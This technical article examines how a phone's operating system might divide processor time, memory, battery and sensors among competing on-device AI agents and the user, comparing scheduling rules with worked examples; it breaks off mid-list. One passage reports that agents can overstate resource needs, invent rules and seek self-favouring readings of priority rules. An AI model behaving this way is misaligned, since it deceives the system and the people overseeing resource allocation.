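# Arbitrating Scarce Device Resources Between Competing AI Agents and the User

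## Device resources and the agents that compete for them

An AI agent is software that uses a language model in a loop with tools, such as a mailbox or a web browser, to work on a task over many steps. Phones and computers can now run several agents at once, all sharing the processor, memory, battery, sensors and screen with the user. The arbiter is the part of the operating system that divides these resources, deciding which agent gets each one, when and for how long.

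Suppose a phone's AI chip has just started processing a long thread of new email for a mail-sorting agent when the user, standing in a shop, asks another agent whether a coffee machine is cheaper elsewhere. If the chip finishes the thread first, the user may wait an extra 15 seconds for the answer to begin. If it abandons the thread, the mail-sorting agent has to start reading it again.

Ordinary users already experience a milder version of this conflict. In September 2026, Lovejoy's *Battery draining faster after updating to iOS 27?* (2026) reassured iPhone owners whose batteries were running down faster after the update. TechSpot's *Apple iOS 27 is draining iPhone batteries faster* (2026) listed rebuilding search indexes, refreshing apps and downloading system files as likely causes. Apple had warned of a "temporary impact on battery life and thermal performance" a year earlier, according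 to MacRumors' *Apple Says Installing iOS 26 Might Impact Battery Life* (2025). Search indexing is not an agent, but it also drains the battery while someone is using the phone, to do useful work that nobody is waiting for.

Phones with agents from several companies are also on sale. Samsung announced in *Galaxy AI Expands Multi-Agent Ecosystem To Give Users More Choice and Flexibility* (2026) that the search company Perplexity's agent would join the others on its flagship phones. Android Authority reported that Perplexity's software can read and write in built-in apps such as Notes and Calendar. In the same product announcement, Samsung said that nearly eight in ten users rely on more than two types of agent, but the figure comes from its own unpublished research.

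Some of these agents barely use the phone's processor. Grush (2026), in *5 AI agents you can actually use on Android in 2026*, notes that Anthropic's Claude Duet and Meta's Muse run on remote virtual machines, so Duet keeps working with the phone switched off. The agents that compete for processor and memory are therefore mostly those whose models run on the device, an arrangement developers choose for privacy and quick responses.

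### What is scarce

A phone's main chip contains three kinds of processor. The CPU handles general work, the graphics processor (GPU) draws the screen and does other highly parallel arithmetic, and the neural processing unit (NPU) runs neural networks using little power. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists their peak speeds as roughly 0.5, 4 and more than 15 trillion operations a second, respectively. These figures are only loosely comparable because they use different number formats. All three processors share one main memory.

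That memory can run short in two ways, the first of which is capacity. The current iPhone 17 Pro and Galaxy S26 Ultra have 12 GB each, according to Artificial Analysis' benchmark page *Consumer Inference Systems*, but a single app can count on far less. *Mobile AI is different* (2026) estimates that an app on an 8 GB phone can reliably use about 2 GB before the system is likely to kill it, and adds that the Pixel 11 Pro has less memory than its predecessor. A single agent can need more than 2 GB. In *CORE* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model operating apps on a Xiaomi 15 Pro used just under 7 GB, kept around eight processor cores busy and took about 140 seconds per task.

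The other limit is bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and the processors. It matters more for language models than for most software, as the calculation for the example phone below shows.

Battery and heat limit the use of every other device resource. Artificial Analysis puts the power range for models at 2 to 20 watts on phones and 15 watts to 2 kilowatts on laptops and workstations. A phone has no fan and is often in someone's hand, so *EnerInfer* (2026), a system that sets chip speeds for on-device models, predicts the temperature of the phone's outer shell.

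Operating systems make background time scarce. The app the user is looking at runs fairly freely in the foreground, while everything else runs in the background, where the system limits how long and how often it can work.

Sensors and the screen are hard to share. Two agents can sometimes read the same motion data, but they cannot point the camera in different directions at once. Many agents operate apps as a person would, so they need the screen. *AgentOS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that read the pixels and simulate taps and keystrokes because they still run as ordinary programs on systems built for people. While an agent works this way on the main display, the user cannot use the screen.

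### A phone with four agents

An invented phone makes these limits easier to follow. It has one NPU, 4 GB of memory available to models and a battery of 19 watt-hours. Its agents share one language model of 3 billion parameters, which takes up 2 GB, reads 800 tokens a second and writes 20. A token is a word or a piece of one. All of these figures are illustrative, and so are the agents:

| Agent | What it does | What it mainly needs |
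|---|---|---|
| Mail sorter | Reads new mail, ranks it and drafts replies | NPU, memory for long threads |
| Price watcher (third-party) | Checks shops and answers questions about prices | Background time, NPU |
| Photo indexer (from the operating system's maker) | Describes pictures so that the user can search them | NPU, battery |
| Health monitor | Listens and watches for falls or changes in breathing | Microphone, motion sensors |

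Language models read prompts faster than they write answers because the two stages work differently. During prefill, the model reads the whole prompt and can process many tokens in parallel, so its speed is limited by how much arithmetic the chip can do. During decode, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory again for each token. The model also saves intermediate results for every token it has read or written, to avoid computing them twice. The saved results for one conversation or task are called the KV cache.

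In the shop, the question and a product page might come to 1,600 tokens, which take 2 seconds to read, and a 60-token answer takes 3 seconds to write. The email thread ahead of them has 12,000 tokens, which is why it takes 15 seconds to read. The arbiter could pause the mail sorter without losing its work if the phone keeps the half-built KV cache in memory. But the model leaves only 2 GB free for the caches of all four agents, and each cache grows as its task goes on. *Efficient On-Device Agents via Adaptive Context Management* (2025) points out that agents that stay running accumulate tool descriptions, messages and results, so fitting the model into memory is only part of the problem.

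The speeds are realistic. On recent Qualcomm-based phones, Cai and colleagues ran a 3-billion-parameter model that processed prompts at 616 to 815 tokens a second on the NPU with the chipmaker's own software. The same setup generated only 9 to 12 tokens a second, while the CPU generated about 30 with other software. They tested cool phones in airplane mode with the screen off, so a warm phone in daily use may well be slower.

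Generating 20 tokens a second with a 2 GB model requires reading about 40 GB a second from memory. *Characterizing Mobile SoC for Accelerating Heterogeneous LLM Inference* (2025) found that no single processor on a Snapdragon 8 Gen 3 phone chip exceeded 40 to 45 GB a second during decode, while the GPU and NPU together reached around 60. If a second agent moved to the GPU, the two agents would therefore have enough bandwidth for roughly 30 tokens a second between them, not 40. A system can partly avoid this limit by generating tokens for both agents in a single pass over the parameters, which is one reason for agents to share a model.

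*EnerInfer* found that everyday foreground apps had a negligible effect on the speed of an on-device model, because they use little memory bandwidth and don't use the NPU. Memory-intensive apps were the exception. An agent can therefore run fairly well alongside a browser, but contention becomes a problem when two agents generate text at the same time.

Energy use also adds up quickly. Suppose the photo indexer must process 5,000 pictures, reading 400 tokens and writing 40 for each. At the example phone's speeds, the job takes about three and a half hours. On one of the phones that Cai and colleagues tested, reading a token on the NPU used about 0.013 joules and writing one on the CPU used about 0.29. At those rates, the job needs about 23 watt-hours, which is more than a full charge. Software tuning could save up to 53% of the energy on the NPU, by the same study's estimate, but the job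 should clearly still run while the phone is charging.

### Work with someone waiting and work without

*Agent.xpu* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a scheduling system for agents on laptop chips, distinguishes reactive tasks, which the user has just requested and is waiting for, from proactive tasks, which an agent starts by itself in the background. It gives reactive tasks priority, so the coffee-machine question would go ahead of the photo index.

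A task can become more proactive while it runs. If someone asks the price watcher to compare forty hotels and then pockets the phone, they are no longer waiting, so the rest of the job is closer to proactive work. The health monitor is harder to classify. Wei and colleagues describe proactive work as having no hard deadlines, but an agent that has just detected the sound of a fall has a very short deadline, even though nobody made a request.

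An arbiter has a few basic ways to keep resources available. Preemption pauses a running task so that a more urgent one can use the resource. Admission control refuses or delays a task before it starts if there would not be enough resources for it. A quota is a fixed cap on what one app or agent may use in a period, such as ten minutes of NPU time a day for the price watcher. A lease gives exclusive use of a resource and expires automatically at a set time, which suits a microphone.

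These tools can also leave a task waiting indefinitely because others always go first, which is called starvation. For example, a photo indexer that always gives way on a busy phone may never finish. If agents can get resources sooner by calling their work urgent, many will learn to do so. Economists call a rule strategy-proof when no agent gains by misstating its needs or urgency. Choosing a sharing rule and protecting it against gaming are large, separate problems.

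### Why agents are harder to share among than apps

An agent chooses each step based on the result of the last one, so the length of its job is unknown at the start, unlike that of an app that shrinks 200 photos in 200 similar steps. *TokenCast* (2026), a paper on forecasting agents' token use, points out that an open-ended agent's run has no complete plan that a scheduler could inspect in advance.

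The best measurements come from coding agents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models on 500 programming tasks, four times each. The run that used the most tokens on a task typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest, and at the extreme 30 times as many. The agents' own forecasts, made beforehand, correlated only weakly with actual use (0.39 at best), and every model guessed too low. A mail sorter's jobs are shorter and more alike than software repairs, so its token use on a phone probably varies less. But the cause of the uncertainty is the same, and overruns are likely when an arbiter plans around an agent's own estimate.

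Agents' memory use also varies widely. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 coding-agent runs on a desktop machine and found that peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB depending on the task. In the worst run the peak was 15.4 times the average, and such bursts lasted a second or two. Reserving enough for the peak wastes most of the memory, while reserving only the average risks a crash. Killing an agent destroys the context it has built up, and a rerun may not produce the same result because it can take a different path. According to *AgentLens* (2026), an agent waiting for a reply from a remote model needs almost no processor time but must keep its conversation in memory. An arbiter can therefore take the processor away from a waiting agent quite freely, but must be much more careful about taking away the agent's memory.

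Demand also tends to grow to fill whatever is available. The price watcher can check ten shops or a hundred, hourly or every minute, and each extra check has a small chance of being useful. Ordinary apps can poll too often as well, but an agent can always reread, retry or look into one more possibility. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, accuracy stopped rising after a moderate level of resource use, and the runs that used more showed more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Models generally used more on the tasks that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved. The experiments did not vary the supply to test whether use followed it, but they do show that agents can't reliably tell when to stop, so something outside the agent has to set the limit.

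Agents may also have different principals, the people or companies whose goals they serve. The mail sorter may serve only the user. The price watcher's maker might earn a commission on purchases, and the photo indexer comes from the company that also wrote the arbiter. Apps have always served mixed interests too, but an agent decides while it runs how to pursue its principals' goals, including how aggressively to request resources.

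Finally, an agent can read the rules and argue about them. In the system Zheng and colleagues built, an agent can declare before a step that it expects to need a lot of memory. If the step runs out of memory, the system returns a message in plain English suggesting a smaller attempt. An ordinary photo app could not act on such advice. But an agent could also overstate its needs. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) had coding agents bid for time on a shared machine, give reasons and send one another private messages. The agents made up their own rules and cited them in later rounds. Because the experiment invited them to negotiate, it is better evidence of what agents can do than of what a price watcher would do unprompted. It still suggests that agents will be able to look for the reading of a written priority rule that favours them.

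### The user's two roles

The user competes with the agents for device resources. The person in the shop may need the NPU at the same time as the mail sorter. The user is also the person the arbiter should serve, and it should consider their interests this evening and next week as well as now.

The two roles usually don't conflict, and putting the user first causes little delay. Wei and colleagues assume at most one user request at a time, and the coffee-machine question occupies the model for 5 seconds, which hardly slows the photo indexer. The case for a user-first rule weakens as requests take longer. The agent in *CORE* needed 140 seconds per task, and a person can start such a task with one sentence without knowing how long it will take.

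A user's request can also conflict with the user's other needs. At six in the evening, the example phone has 20% of its charge left and holds the user's ticket for a train at half past ten. The user asks for every picture of an old friend, and the indexer has not yet processed any of the 5,000 photos. This is reactive work, so a simple priority rule starts it immediately. At the rates above, the battery runs out after about 34 minutes and 800 pictures, and the user loses access to the ticket.

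The indexer is doing what the user asked, and the user also benefits from the sorted mail and the fall alarm. Much of the conflict is therefore between what the user wants now and what they will want later, with the companies' interests mixed in. An arbiter that always follows the latest tap will sometimes leave the user without a working device when they need it. One that overrules the tap makes a personal decision for the user with little information about their circumstances, since they may have a charger in their bag or a paper copy of the ticket. A warning with an estimate of the consequences would leave the choice with the user, but agents are bad at making such estimates.

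## Choosing a rule for dividing a resource

An arbiter needs a rule for deciding which agent goes next or how much of a resource each agent gets. Operating systems have used most of the candidate rules for decades, and researchers have recently tried several of them on AI agents.

The example phone's NPU illustrates the differences. In the shop, the email thread that the mail sorter has just started takes 15 seconds, the coffee-machine question takes 5, and the photo indexer has 5,000 pictures waiting at 2.5 seconds each. For simplicity, the figures below assume that the NPU handles one task at a time and switches between tasks instantly. Real accelerators lose some time when they pause a task, so the figures are slightly optimistic.

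### First come, first served and round robin

First come, first served runs each task to the end in order of arrival. It requires no information about the tasks and spends no time switching between them, and no task waits forever as long as every task ends. In the shop, though, the user gets the full answer after 20 seconds, 15 of which are spent waiting in the queue. If the photo indexer had submitted all its pictures as one job a moment earlier, the wait would be three and a half hours.

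When short jobs have to wait behind a long one, textbooks call it the convoy effect. In an example from Arpaci-Dusseau's *Scheduling*, a 100-second job arrives just ahead of two 10-second jobs, and the three finish after 110 seconds on average. Running the short jobs first would cut the average to 50. Agents are prone to convoys because their running times vary so much. *PRESAGE* (Zhu, Fan and Zhu, 2026) tested three existing agent schedulers on GPU servers with a mix of 60% simple agents, 30% medium ones and 10% complex ones. Even the best took nearly twice as long per job, on average, as an idealised scheduler that had the true running times in advance and ran the shortest jobs first.

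Shortest job first gives the lowest average completion time, but it needs running times that nobody has in advance, and it can starve long jobs. In *Justitia*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) submitted one large summarising job to a GPU server and then a small agent every second. When the scheduler always picked the agent with the least work left, the large job finished later the more small agents they added.

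Round robin gives each waiting task a short slice of time in turn. With one-second slices, the question and the email thread alternate, and the answer is complete after 10 seconds, although the text appears in bursts. Every task gets its first turn quickly, but each additional agent delays the user's answer. With three other agents in the rotation, the answer takes 20 seconds, no better than first come, first served.

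*AIOS* (Mei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared first come, first served with round robin in an early prototype, a software layer that queues agents' requests to a language model. The tests ran up to 250 agents at once on a single graphics card that could process one prompt at a time. First come, first served finished the whole batch in 74.2 minutes. Round robin took 77.3 minutes because saving and restoring half-written answers takes time, but it shortened the long waits, so that 90% of all waits were under 4.2 minutes, compared with 5.0 under first come, first served.

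Both rules did far better than having no queue, and the difference between them was much smaller. Without a queue, agents sent prompts at any time and retried those that failed when the card ran out of memory, and the batch took 152.1 minutes. The test probably understates how much the choice of rule matters when a five-second question has to wait for a three-hour indexing job, because its agents were all solving short programming problems.

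### Strict priority

Under strict priority, the arbiter sorts tasks into classes and always serves the highest class that has work waiting. This minimises delay for the top class. If the user's requests are in that class, the coffee-machine answer takes 5 seconds, the shortest time possible under any rule. Wei and colleagues use strict priority with two classes, placing reactive tasks ahead of proactive ones.

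Real failures show why some form of priority is necessary. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) draws on bug reports from six agent frameworks. In one report, a user's message waited more than six hours because background tasks had taken all the system's execution slots.

Strict priority can starve lower classes of the resource, and it depends on putting each task in the right class. If the device sorted tasks only by whether the user requested them, a fall alarm would wait behind the coffee-machine question, and the hotel comparison would keep top priority even after the user had pocketed the phone.

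*HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) uses four priority levels and, within each level, runs the task with the lowest estimated token use first. It sets a task's priority on arrival and doesn't adjust it later. The system manages coding agents that run on one computer but share an account with a cloud model provider, which limits requests per minute. When the researchers launched 11 such agents at once without HIVEMIND, three crashed after using about 45,000 tokens each. They estimate that starting the agents five seconds apart would have prevented all three crashes.

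They then tested HiveMind, mostly against a mock server that imitated a cloud provider. With ten or more agents, HiveMind cut the proportion of agents that failed from 72–100% to 0–18%. The same 11-agent scenario ended with two failures in one set of results and none in another, so small differences mean little. When they switched off HiveMind's parts one at a time, automatic retrying mattered most, and 64% of agents failed without it. They never switched off the priority levels, so the results provide almost no evidence about strict priority.

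A small test in the same study is more relevant to a phone. Ten agents sharing a model on the local machine all finished, with or without HiveMind, because the model's own software queued their requests. Contention for a local model is more likely to slow agents down than crash them, at least until memory runs out.

### Multilevel feedback queues

An arbiter can also set priorities by watching how long tasks run. In a multilevel feedback queue, every new task starts in the top queue. A task that uses up its time allowance drops to the next queue, and the arbiter serves a lower queue only when the higher ones are empty. It periodically moves waiting tasks back up so that none starves. The aim, which suits agents well, is to finish short tasks quickly without knowing in advance which ones are short.

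With an allowance of 5 seconds, the email thread runs for 5 seconds and drops to a lower queue, and then the question finishes at 10 seconds. Round robin gives the same result with two tasks, but with an allowance, additional long-running agents no longer slow the user down because they have already dropped out of the top queue.

If the arbiter treats every request as a new task, the photo indexer never leaves the top queue, because its job consists of 5,000 requests of 2.5 seconds each. The arbiter therefore has to count running time against the agent or the whole job. But an agent that spends 140 seconds operating apps, like the one in *CORE*, would then drop to the level of background work while the user is still watching it.

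*AgentRM* uses three such queues, for messages from users, work that agents delegate to other agents, and background chores. It also checks every 5 seconds for requests that have hung for more than 30 seconds, and restarts or ends them. In a simulation of high load, with 280 requests from 10 agents, 95% of requests finished within 323 seconds, compared with 640 under first come, first served. The number of hung requests blocking a slot fell from 29 to 7. The reduction in the 95% completion time was larger, at 86%, in a simulated scenario where 30% of requests hung.

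Most of this improvement probably comes from clearing hung requests, which the other schedulers in the simulation couldn't do, rather than from the queues. In the scenario with a sudden burst of requests, where only one or two hung, the feedback queue's 95th-percentile time was 47 seconds, compared with 50 for first come, first served and 45 for round robin. The simulation also assumed that half of all hung requests would succeed on a second attempt. An arbiter on a phone clearly should detect stuck agents, whatever rule it uses, but the long record of feedback queues in ordinary operating systems is a better reason to use them than this simulation is.

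### Proportional shares

An arbiter can give each task a fixed proportion of the resource instead of ranking the tasks. The best-known method is the lottery, which Waldspurger and Weihl introduced in *Lottery Scheduling* (1994). Each task holds a number of tickets. Before every time slice, the arbiter draws a ticket at random, and the task that holds it runs.

Suppose the question holds 60 tickets, and the email thread and the photo indexer hold 20 each. With one-second slices, the answer takes a little over 8 seconds on average, but about 6% of such questions would take more than 12 seconds. Starvation is very unlikely, since the indexer has only about a 1% chance of losing 20 draws in a row.

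Waldspurger and Weihl's *Stride Scheduling* (1995) removes the randomness. Each task has a counter that increases whenever the task runs, by smaller steps if the task holds more tickets. The task with the lowest counter runs next. The answer would then take 7 to 9 seconds, depending on how the arbiter breaks ties.

Waldspurger and Weihl also let a group issue tickets in its own currency, backed by a fixed number of the system's tickets. If the price watcher's maker installed two more agents, the three would divide that company's existing share, and the mail sorter would keep its own. Tasks can also lend each other tickets. If the price watcher needs the mail sorter to find an old receipt before it can answer the user, it can lend the mail sorter its tickets to speed up the search.

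Proportional sharing does not account for how urgent a task is. In the lottery, the user waits 8 seconds instead of 5, and the photo indexer doesn't finish a single picture in that time. This problem also appeared in practice when researchers put a plain lottery into the FreeBSD operating system and it responded less well to interactive programs than the existing priority scheduler.

### Max-min fairness

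Fixed proportions also leave open what to do with a share that its owner doesn't need. Max-min fairness makes the smallest allocation as large as possible. The arbiter raises everyone's allocation at the same rate, stops for any agent that has all it asked for, and continues with the others until the resource runs out. The rule's main guarantee, as *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) points out, is that each of *n* users gets at least 1/*n* of the resource, or everything they asked for if that is less. The paper extends the rule to several resources.

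If the health monitor requests 5% of the NPU and the other three agents request as much as possible, the monitor gets its 5% and the others get just under 32% each. The monitor's share is therefore safe however much the others request. But the coffee-machine answer now takes 16 seconds, because the arbiter treats the question as one of three equal claims. Weights can correct this, as in a lottery, but someone has to choose them. If the question has eight times the weight of each of the other two, it gets 76% of the NPU and takes under 7 seconds.

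### Dominant Resource Fairness

Agents usually need several resources at once, in different proportions. Ghodsi and colleagues show that adding up each agent's percentages of the NPU and of memory, then making the totals equal, can leave someone worse off than splitting each resource evenly. In their example, one of two users ends up with 43% of each resource.

An alternative, Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF), is based only on each agent's dominant resource, the one of which it uses the largest fraction. That fraction is the agent's dominant share. DRF applies max-min fairness to the dominant shares, so whenever there is room, the arbiter starts a task for the agent with the smallest dominant share.

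Suppose two agents share 100% of the NPU's time and 2 GB (2,000 MB) of memory for caches:

| | NPU time per task | Memory per task | Dominant resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5% | 200 MB (10% of the total) | Memory |
| Agent B | 15% | 100 MB (5% of the total) | NPU |

If A runs *a* tasks and B runs *b*, their dominant shares are 10*a*% and 15*b*%. These are equal when *b* is two thirds of *a*. The tasks then use 5*a* + 15*b* = 15*a* percent of the NPU, so the NPU is full when *a* is about 6.7 and *b* is about 4.4. Each agent has a dominant share of two thirds. Together they use only 1,778 MB of memory, so the NPU is the limiting resource.

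*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) gives a shortcut that confirms the result. It divides each agent's demands by that agent's dominant demand. This gives agent A values of ½ for the NPU and 1 for memory, and agent B values of 1 for the NPU and ⅓ for memory. The values sum to 1½ for the NPU and 1⅓ for memory. The common dominant share is 1 divided by the larger sum, or two thirds.

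DRF lets each agent run a third more tasks than it could with half of every resource. With an even split, A would run 5 tasks, limited by memory, and B would run 3.3, limited by the NPU. The gain comes from the difference in their needs, so two agents that needed the same mix of resources would gain nothing.

But part of a task is often useless. Rounding down gives A 6 tasks and B 4, which leaves 10% of the NPU and 400 MB free. Another task for B doesn't fit, but two more for A fit exactly. The arbiter can either leave that capacity unused or let A run 8 tasks, which raises A's dominant share to 80% while B's stays at 60%. Parkes and colleagues prove that when tasks are indivisible, no rule can be strategy-proof, waste nothing and guarantee everyone at least the value of an equal split.

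They also show that with *m* resources, DRF can achieve as little as about 1/*m* of the best possible total benefit, or about half with two resources. Any rule with even one of these three properties has the same problem: strategy-proofness, the equal-split guarantee, or an allocation in which nobody would prefer someone else's share.

DRF was designed for data centres, and Ghodsi and colleagues left its use in an operating system to future work. Its model assumes that an agent needs resources in fixed proportions. But an agent's cache grows as it works and stays in memory while the agent waits for a web page and uses no NPU time, so the arbiter would have to keep measuring and recalculating. *AgentRM* includes DRF for dividing slots, tokens and memory, but the evaluation doesn't isolate DRF's effect. DRF is still a sensible way to compare an agent that mostly occupies memory with one that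 mostly computes. It doesn't help with a camera or a screen, which only one agent can control at a time.

### What should be equal

All these sharing rules need a unit. Tokens are the easiest to count, but they are a poor measure of processing time. On the example phone, writing a token takes 40 times as long as reading one, so two agents with equal token counts could use very different amounts of time. Virtual Token Counter, a fair scheduler for cloud servers that several of the newer systems use as a baseline, partly corrects for this by counting each written token twice, but on this phone it would have to count each one 40 times.

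Even then, some tokens take longer to generate than others. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measured how long data-centre GPUs take to generate a token as conversations grow. With 32 conversations at once, lengthening each from about 4,000 to 123,000 tokens made generation 2.7 to 3.8 times slower for two of their three models.

Seconds of NPU time are a better unit, but they leave out memory. Yang and colleagues argue that memory is the real bottleneck on GPU servers and measure cost as the cache an agent occupies multiplied by how long it occupies it. For a prompt of *p* tokens and an answer of *d* tokens, they count the tokens in the cache at each step of writing and add them up:

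cost = (*p* + 1) + (*p* + 2) + … + (*p* + *d*) ≈ *pd* + *d*²/2

The coffee-machine question, with 1,600 tokens in and 60 out, uses about 98,000 units. If the mail sorter reads its 12,000-token thread and drafts a 100-token reply, it uses about 1.2 million units, twelve times as many, although it takes only four times as long. In the experiments, replacing this measure with Virtual Token Counter's slowed the average job by up to 42%.

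The formula would need changing for a phone, because it counts only the time spent writing. That is reasonable on a server that reads prompts very quickly. If the mail sorter on the phone read the thread and answered with the single word "urgent", the formula would give about 12,000 units. This is an eighth of the figure for the coffee-machine question, even though the mail task occupies the NPU three times as long.

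Energy is the natural unit on battery power but matters much less when the phone is charging. Finished tasks are the worst unit, even though they are closest to what the user cares about. Describing a picture would count as much as detecting a fall, and an agent could improve its record by splitting its work into smaller tasks.

Lee and colleagues propose equalising slowdown, the time a job takes on the shared system divided by the time it would take alone. Under first come, first served, the coffee-machine question takes 20 seconds instead of 5, a slowdown of 4. The same 15-second delay would slow the photo index by about 0.1%. By this measure, first come, first served is unfair mainly to short tasks, and most users would probably agree.

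Everything slows down on a busy system, so they also score each job by dividing the time an equal split would have given it by the time it got. A score of 1 means a fair share. In the shop, an equal split would have given the question half the NPU for the 15 seconds in which the email thread was running and all of it for the last 5, or 12.5 seconds in total. It used 5, so its score is 2.5. The email thread would have had 7.5 seconds and got 15, so its score is 0.5.

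The Duru system serves the agents with the highest scores first. If memory is full and a waiting agent's score reaches 1, Duru admits it and pauses others. It updates scores from work already done, so it doesn't have to predict how long an agent will run. Across 15 combinations of models, hardware and recorded agent workloads, the 99th-percentile score fell by 44% on average, and throughput was between 92% and 127% of its previous level. Fairness got worse in one combination, where long prompts interfered with agents that were already generating output.

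The same work shows how an efficient system can be unfair. Keeping each agent's cache in memory while it waits for a tool avoids rereading, and in one test this improved the median score from 1.4 to 1.0. But the agents left waiting for memory fared much worse, raising the 99th-percentile score from 6.6 to 10.7.

Duru would need some changes to work on a phone. It relies on speeds measured in advance, which were accurate to within about 2% on average on the GPUs, but a phone slows down as it heats up. Duru can also add GPUs when demand is high, which isn't possible on a phone. A new question's score rises only while the user waits, so Duru would also need a way to put urgent requests first.

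Fairness also doesn't have to hold at every moment. If two 10-second jobs share the NPU equally, both finish at 20 seconds. If they run one after the other, they finish at 10 and 20, so one finishes sooner and neither finishes later. *Justitia* works out the order in which agents would finish under equal sharing, then serves them in that order, letting each use as much of the machine as it can. In the shop, equal sharing would finish the question at 10 seconds and the email thread at 20. Running the question first finishes them at 5 and 20.

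This rule resembles shortest job first but avoids its starvation problem. Each agent gets a fixed number on arrival, equal to the current clock reading plus the agent's expected resource use, and the lowest number goes first. Because the clock keeps advancing, small jobs that arrive late enough get higher numbers than a large job already waiting. Yang and colleagues prove a limit on how much later an agent can finish than it would under equal sharing. The limit grows with the size of the largest job, so it would be too loose to help much on a phone that treats indexing the whole photo library as one job. The indexer could tighten it by submitting photos in batches of fifty.

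With two document-merging agents on one GPU, Justitia cut the average completion time from 210 to 166 seconds without delaying either. In a mix of 300 agents, the average was 57.5% lower than with Virtual Token Counter. Of these agents, 92% finished no later than they would have under Virtual Token Counter, and the worst delay was 26%. Justitia requires forecasts of each agent's resource use, which it gets from a small neural network trained on 100 past runs of each kind of agent. These forecasts were off by 53% on average, but the method tolerates errors well. When Yang and colleagues multiplied or divided the true resource use by random factors of up to 3, the average completion time rose by only 9.5%. A phone that runs the same mail sorter every day could record its past runs, which are likely to be a more reliable basis for forecasts than asking the agent.

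### Equal among whom

The arbiter also has to decide who gets a share. Giving each request an equal share favors agents that make many requests, while dividing equally by agent encourages splitting one agent into several. Lee and colleagues avoid both problems by giving one share to each task that a user starts and dividing it among the agents working on that task. If the price watcher sends out ten helpers to check ten shops, each helper gets a tenth of the price watcher's share.

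The device could also divide the resource among companies, using something like Waldspurger and Weihl's currencies. That would stop a company from gaining capacity by installing more agents. But a company whose agents the user relies on for most things would have no greater claim than a company with one rarely used agent.

Another option is to divide the resource among the user's purposes, such as health, correspondence, shopping and photos. This comes closest to what the phone is for, but it is the hardest to implement because few people could say what percentage of a resource should go to correspondence, and one agent may serve several purposes in the same minute.

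The deeper problem with equal shares is that agents have no claim to them. Fair sharing in data centres protects paying customers from one another, but all the work on a phone is supposed to be for one person. That person gains nothing from an equal split between fall detection and photo descriptions, or between buying tonight's train ticket and doing next month's shopping. Equal shares can even leave every job half done when the battery runs out, although finishing one of them would have been useful.

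Fairness is still valuable as a safeguard. A guaranteed minimum lets the photo index keep making progress and limits the harm from a faulty agent, and equal treatment of companies may keep competition between them fair. These are good reasons to set minimum and maximum shares, but they don't require equal shares within those limits.

Agents can also adapt to how busy the system is. Zhu and colleagues compared an agent that works through a problem step by step with one that tries several solutions in parallel and merges the answers. Both were right about 62% of the time. On a lightly loaded server, the parallel agent took 20.3 seconds and the step-by-step agent took 26.9. When requests arrived three times as often, the parallel agent took 82.5 seconds and the step-by-step agent took 29.5. An arbiter that reported the phone's load to agents could let them choose the method that uses fewer resources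 when the phone is busy, which might help the user more than adjusting each agent's share any further.

### Matching rules to situations

Little of this evidence comes from personal devices. Duru, Justitia and Presage divide GPU servers in data centres. HiveMind runs on one computer but divides a cloud provider's request limit, and AgentRM divided execution slots in a simulation. AIOS comes closest because it used a single local graphics card, but its setup had no battery constraint and no user waiting for an answer. The reasoning behind the rules should still apply on a phone, but the measured percentages will probably differ.

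No single rule handles the whole example well, so a combination seems best. The fall alarm would go first, then the user's request, and the other agents would divide the rest by weight, with a small guaranteed minimum. Reserving 5% of the NPU for background work would delay the coffee-machine answer by only about a quarter of a second. The photo index would take almost three days of continuous running at 5%, so it would still depend on idle hours, when it could use the whole NPU.

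| Situation | Suitable rule | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Background jobs of similar size, with nobody waiting | First come, first served | One long job holds up the rest |
| A few similar tasks, all with someone waiting | Round robin | Each new task slows all the others |
| An alarm or a short user request competing with background work | Strict priority, with a minimum for the rest | Tasks in the wrong class; starvation without the minimum |
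| Tasks of unknown length without reliable labels | Multilevel feedback queue that charges time to the whole job | A long task drops down while the user is watching |
| Long-running background agents of unequal importance | Proportional shares, preferably by stride scheduling | Shares don't reflect urgency |
| One resource, with some agents needing only a little | Weighted max-min fairness | Someone has to choose the weights |
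| Agents that need different mixes of NPU time and memory | Dominant Resource Fairness | Needs change while the agent runs |
| Recurring jobs whose cost the arbiter can estimate from past runs | Justitia's order of finishing | Very large jobs weaken the guarantee |
| Many multi-step agents of very different lengths | Equal slowdown, as in Duru | Speeds measured in advance drift as the phone heats up |

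## Processor time: answering the user quickly while agents work

Strict priority decides which task runs next but does not interrupt one already running. On the example phone, a background prompt of 8,000 tokens occupies the NPU for 10 seconds. If the NPU has to finish the prompt, a user who asks about the coffee machine just after it starts waits 10 seconds for the NPU to begin processing the question, then 2 more for the first word of the answer. A question that arrives at a random moment during the prompt waits an average of 5 seconds for processing to begin.

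Agents that operate apps can run into this delay repeatedly. *Tandem* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) tested one that takes up to 20 steps per task and pauses after each while the app responds. If the NPU returned to background prompts during every pause, a 20-step task could be delayed by 10 seconds at each step, or more than three minutes in total. If the NPU could switch tasks every tenth of a second, the total delay would be at most 2 seconds.

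### Agent.xpu step by step

Agent.xpu, Wei and colleagues' scheduler, reduces the wait to that level. An NPU or graphics processor runs a language model as a long series of small programs called kernels, each of which does one part of the arithmetic, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Agent.xpu keeps these kernels short and lets each one finish once it starts.

Agent.xpu does most of its preparation once, before any agent runs. It measures how long each kernel takes and how much memory bandwidth and power it uses, then assigns the kernel to a processor. NPUs work best on inputs of a fixed size, so Agent.xpu cuts prompts into fixed-size chunks for the NPU. The attention step, which relates each token to the earlier ones, changes size as the text grows, so it runs on the graphics processor. As a result, the NPU handles most of the prompt processing, while the graphics processor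 generates the response.

Once agents start sending requests, the scheduler works as follows:

1. Each request arrives with a label. Reactive requests join a real-time queue and proactive ones a best-effort queue.
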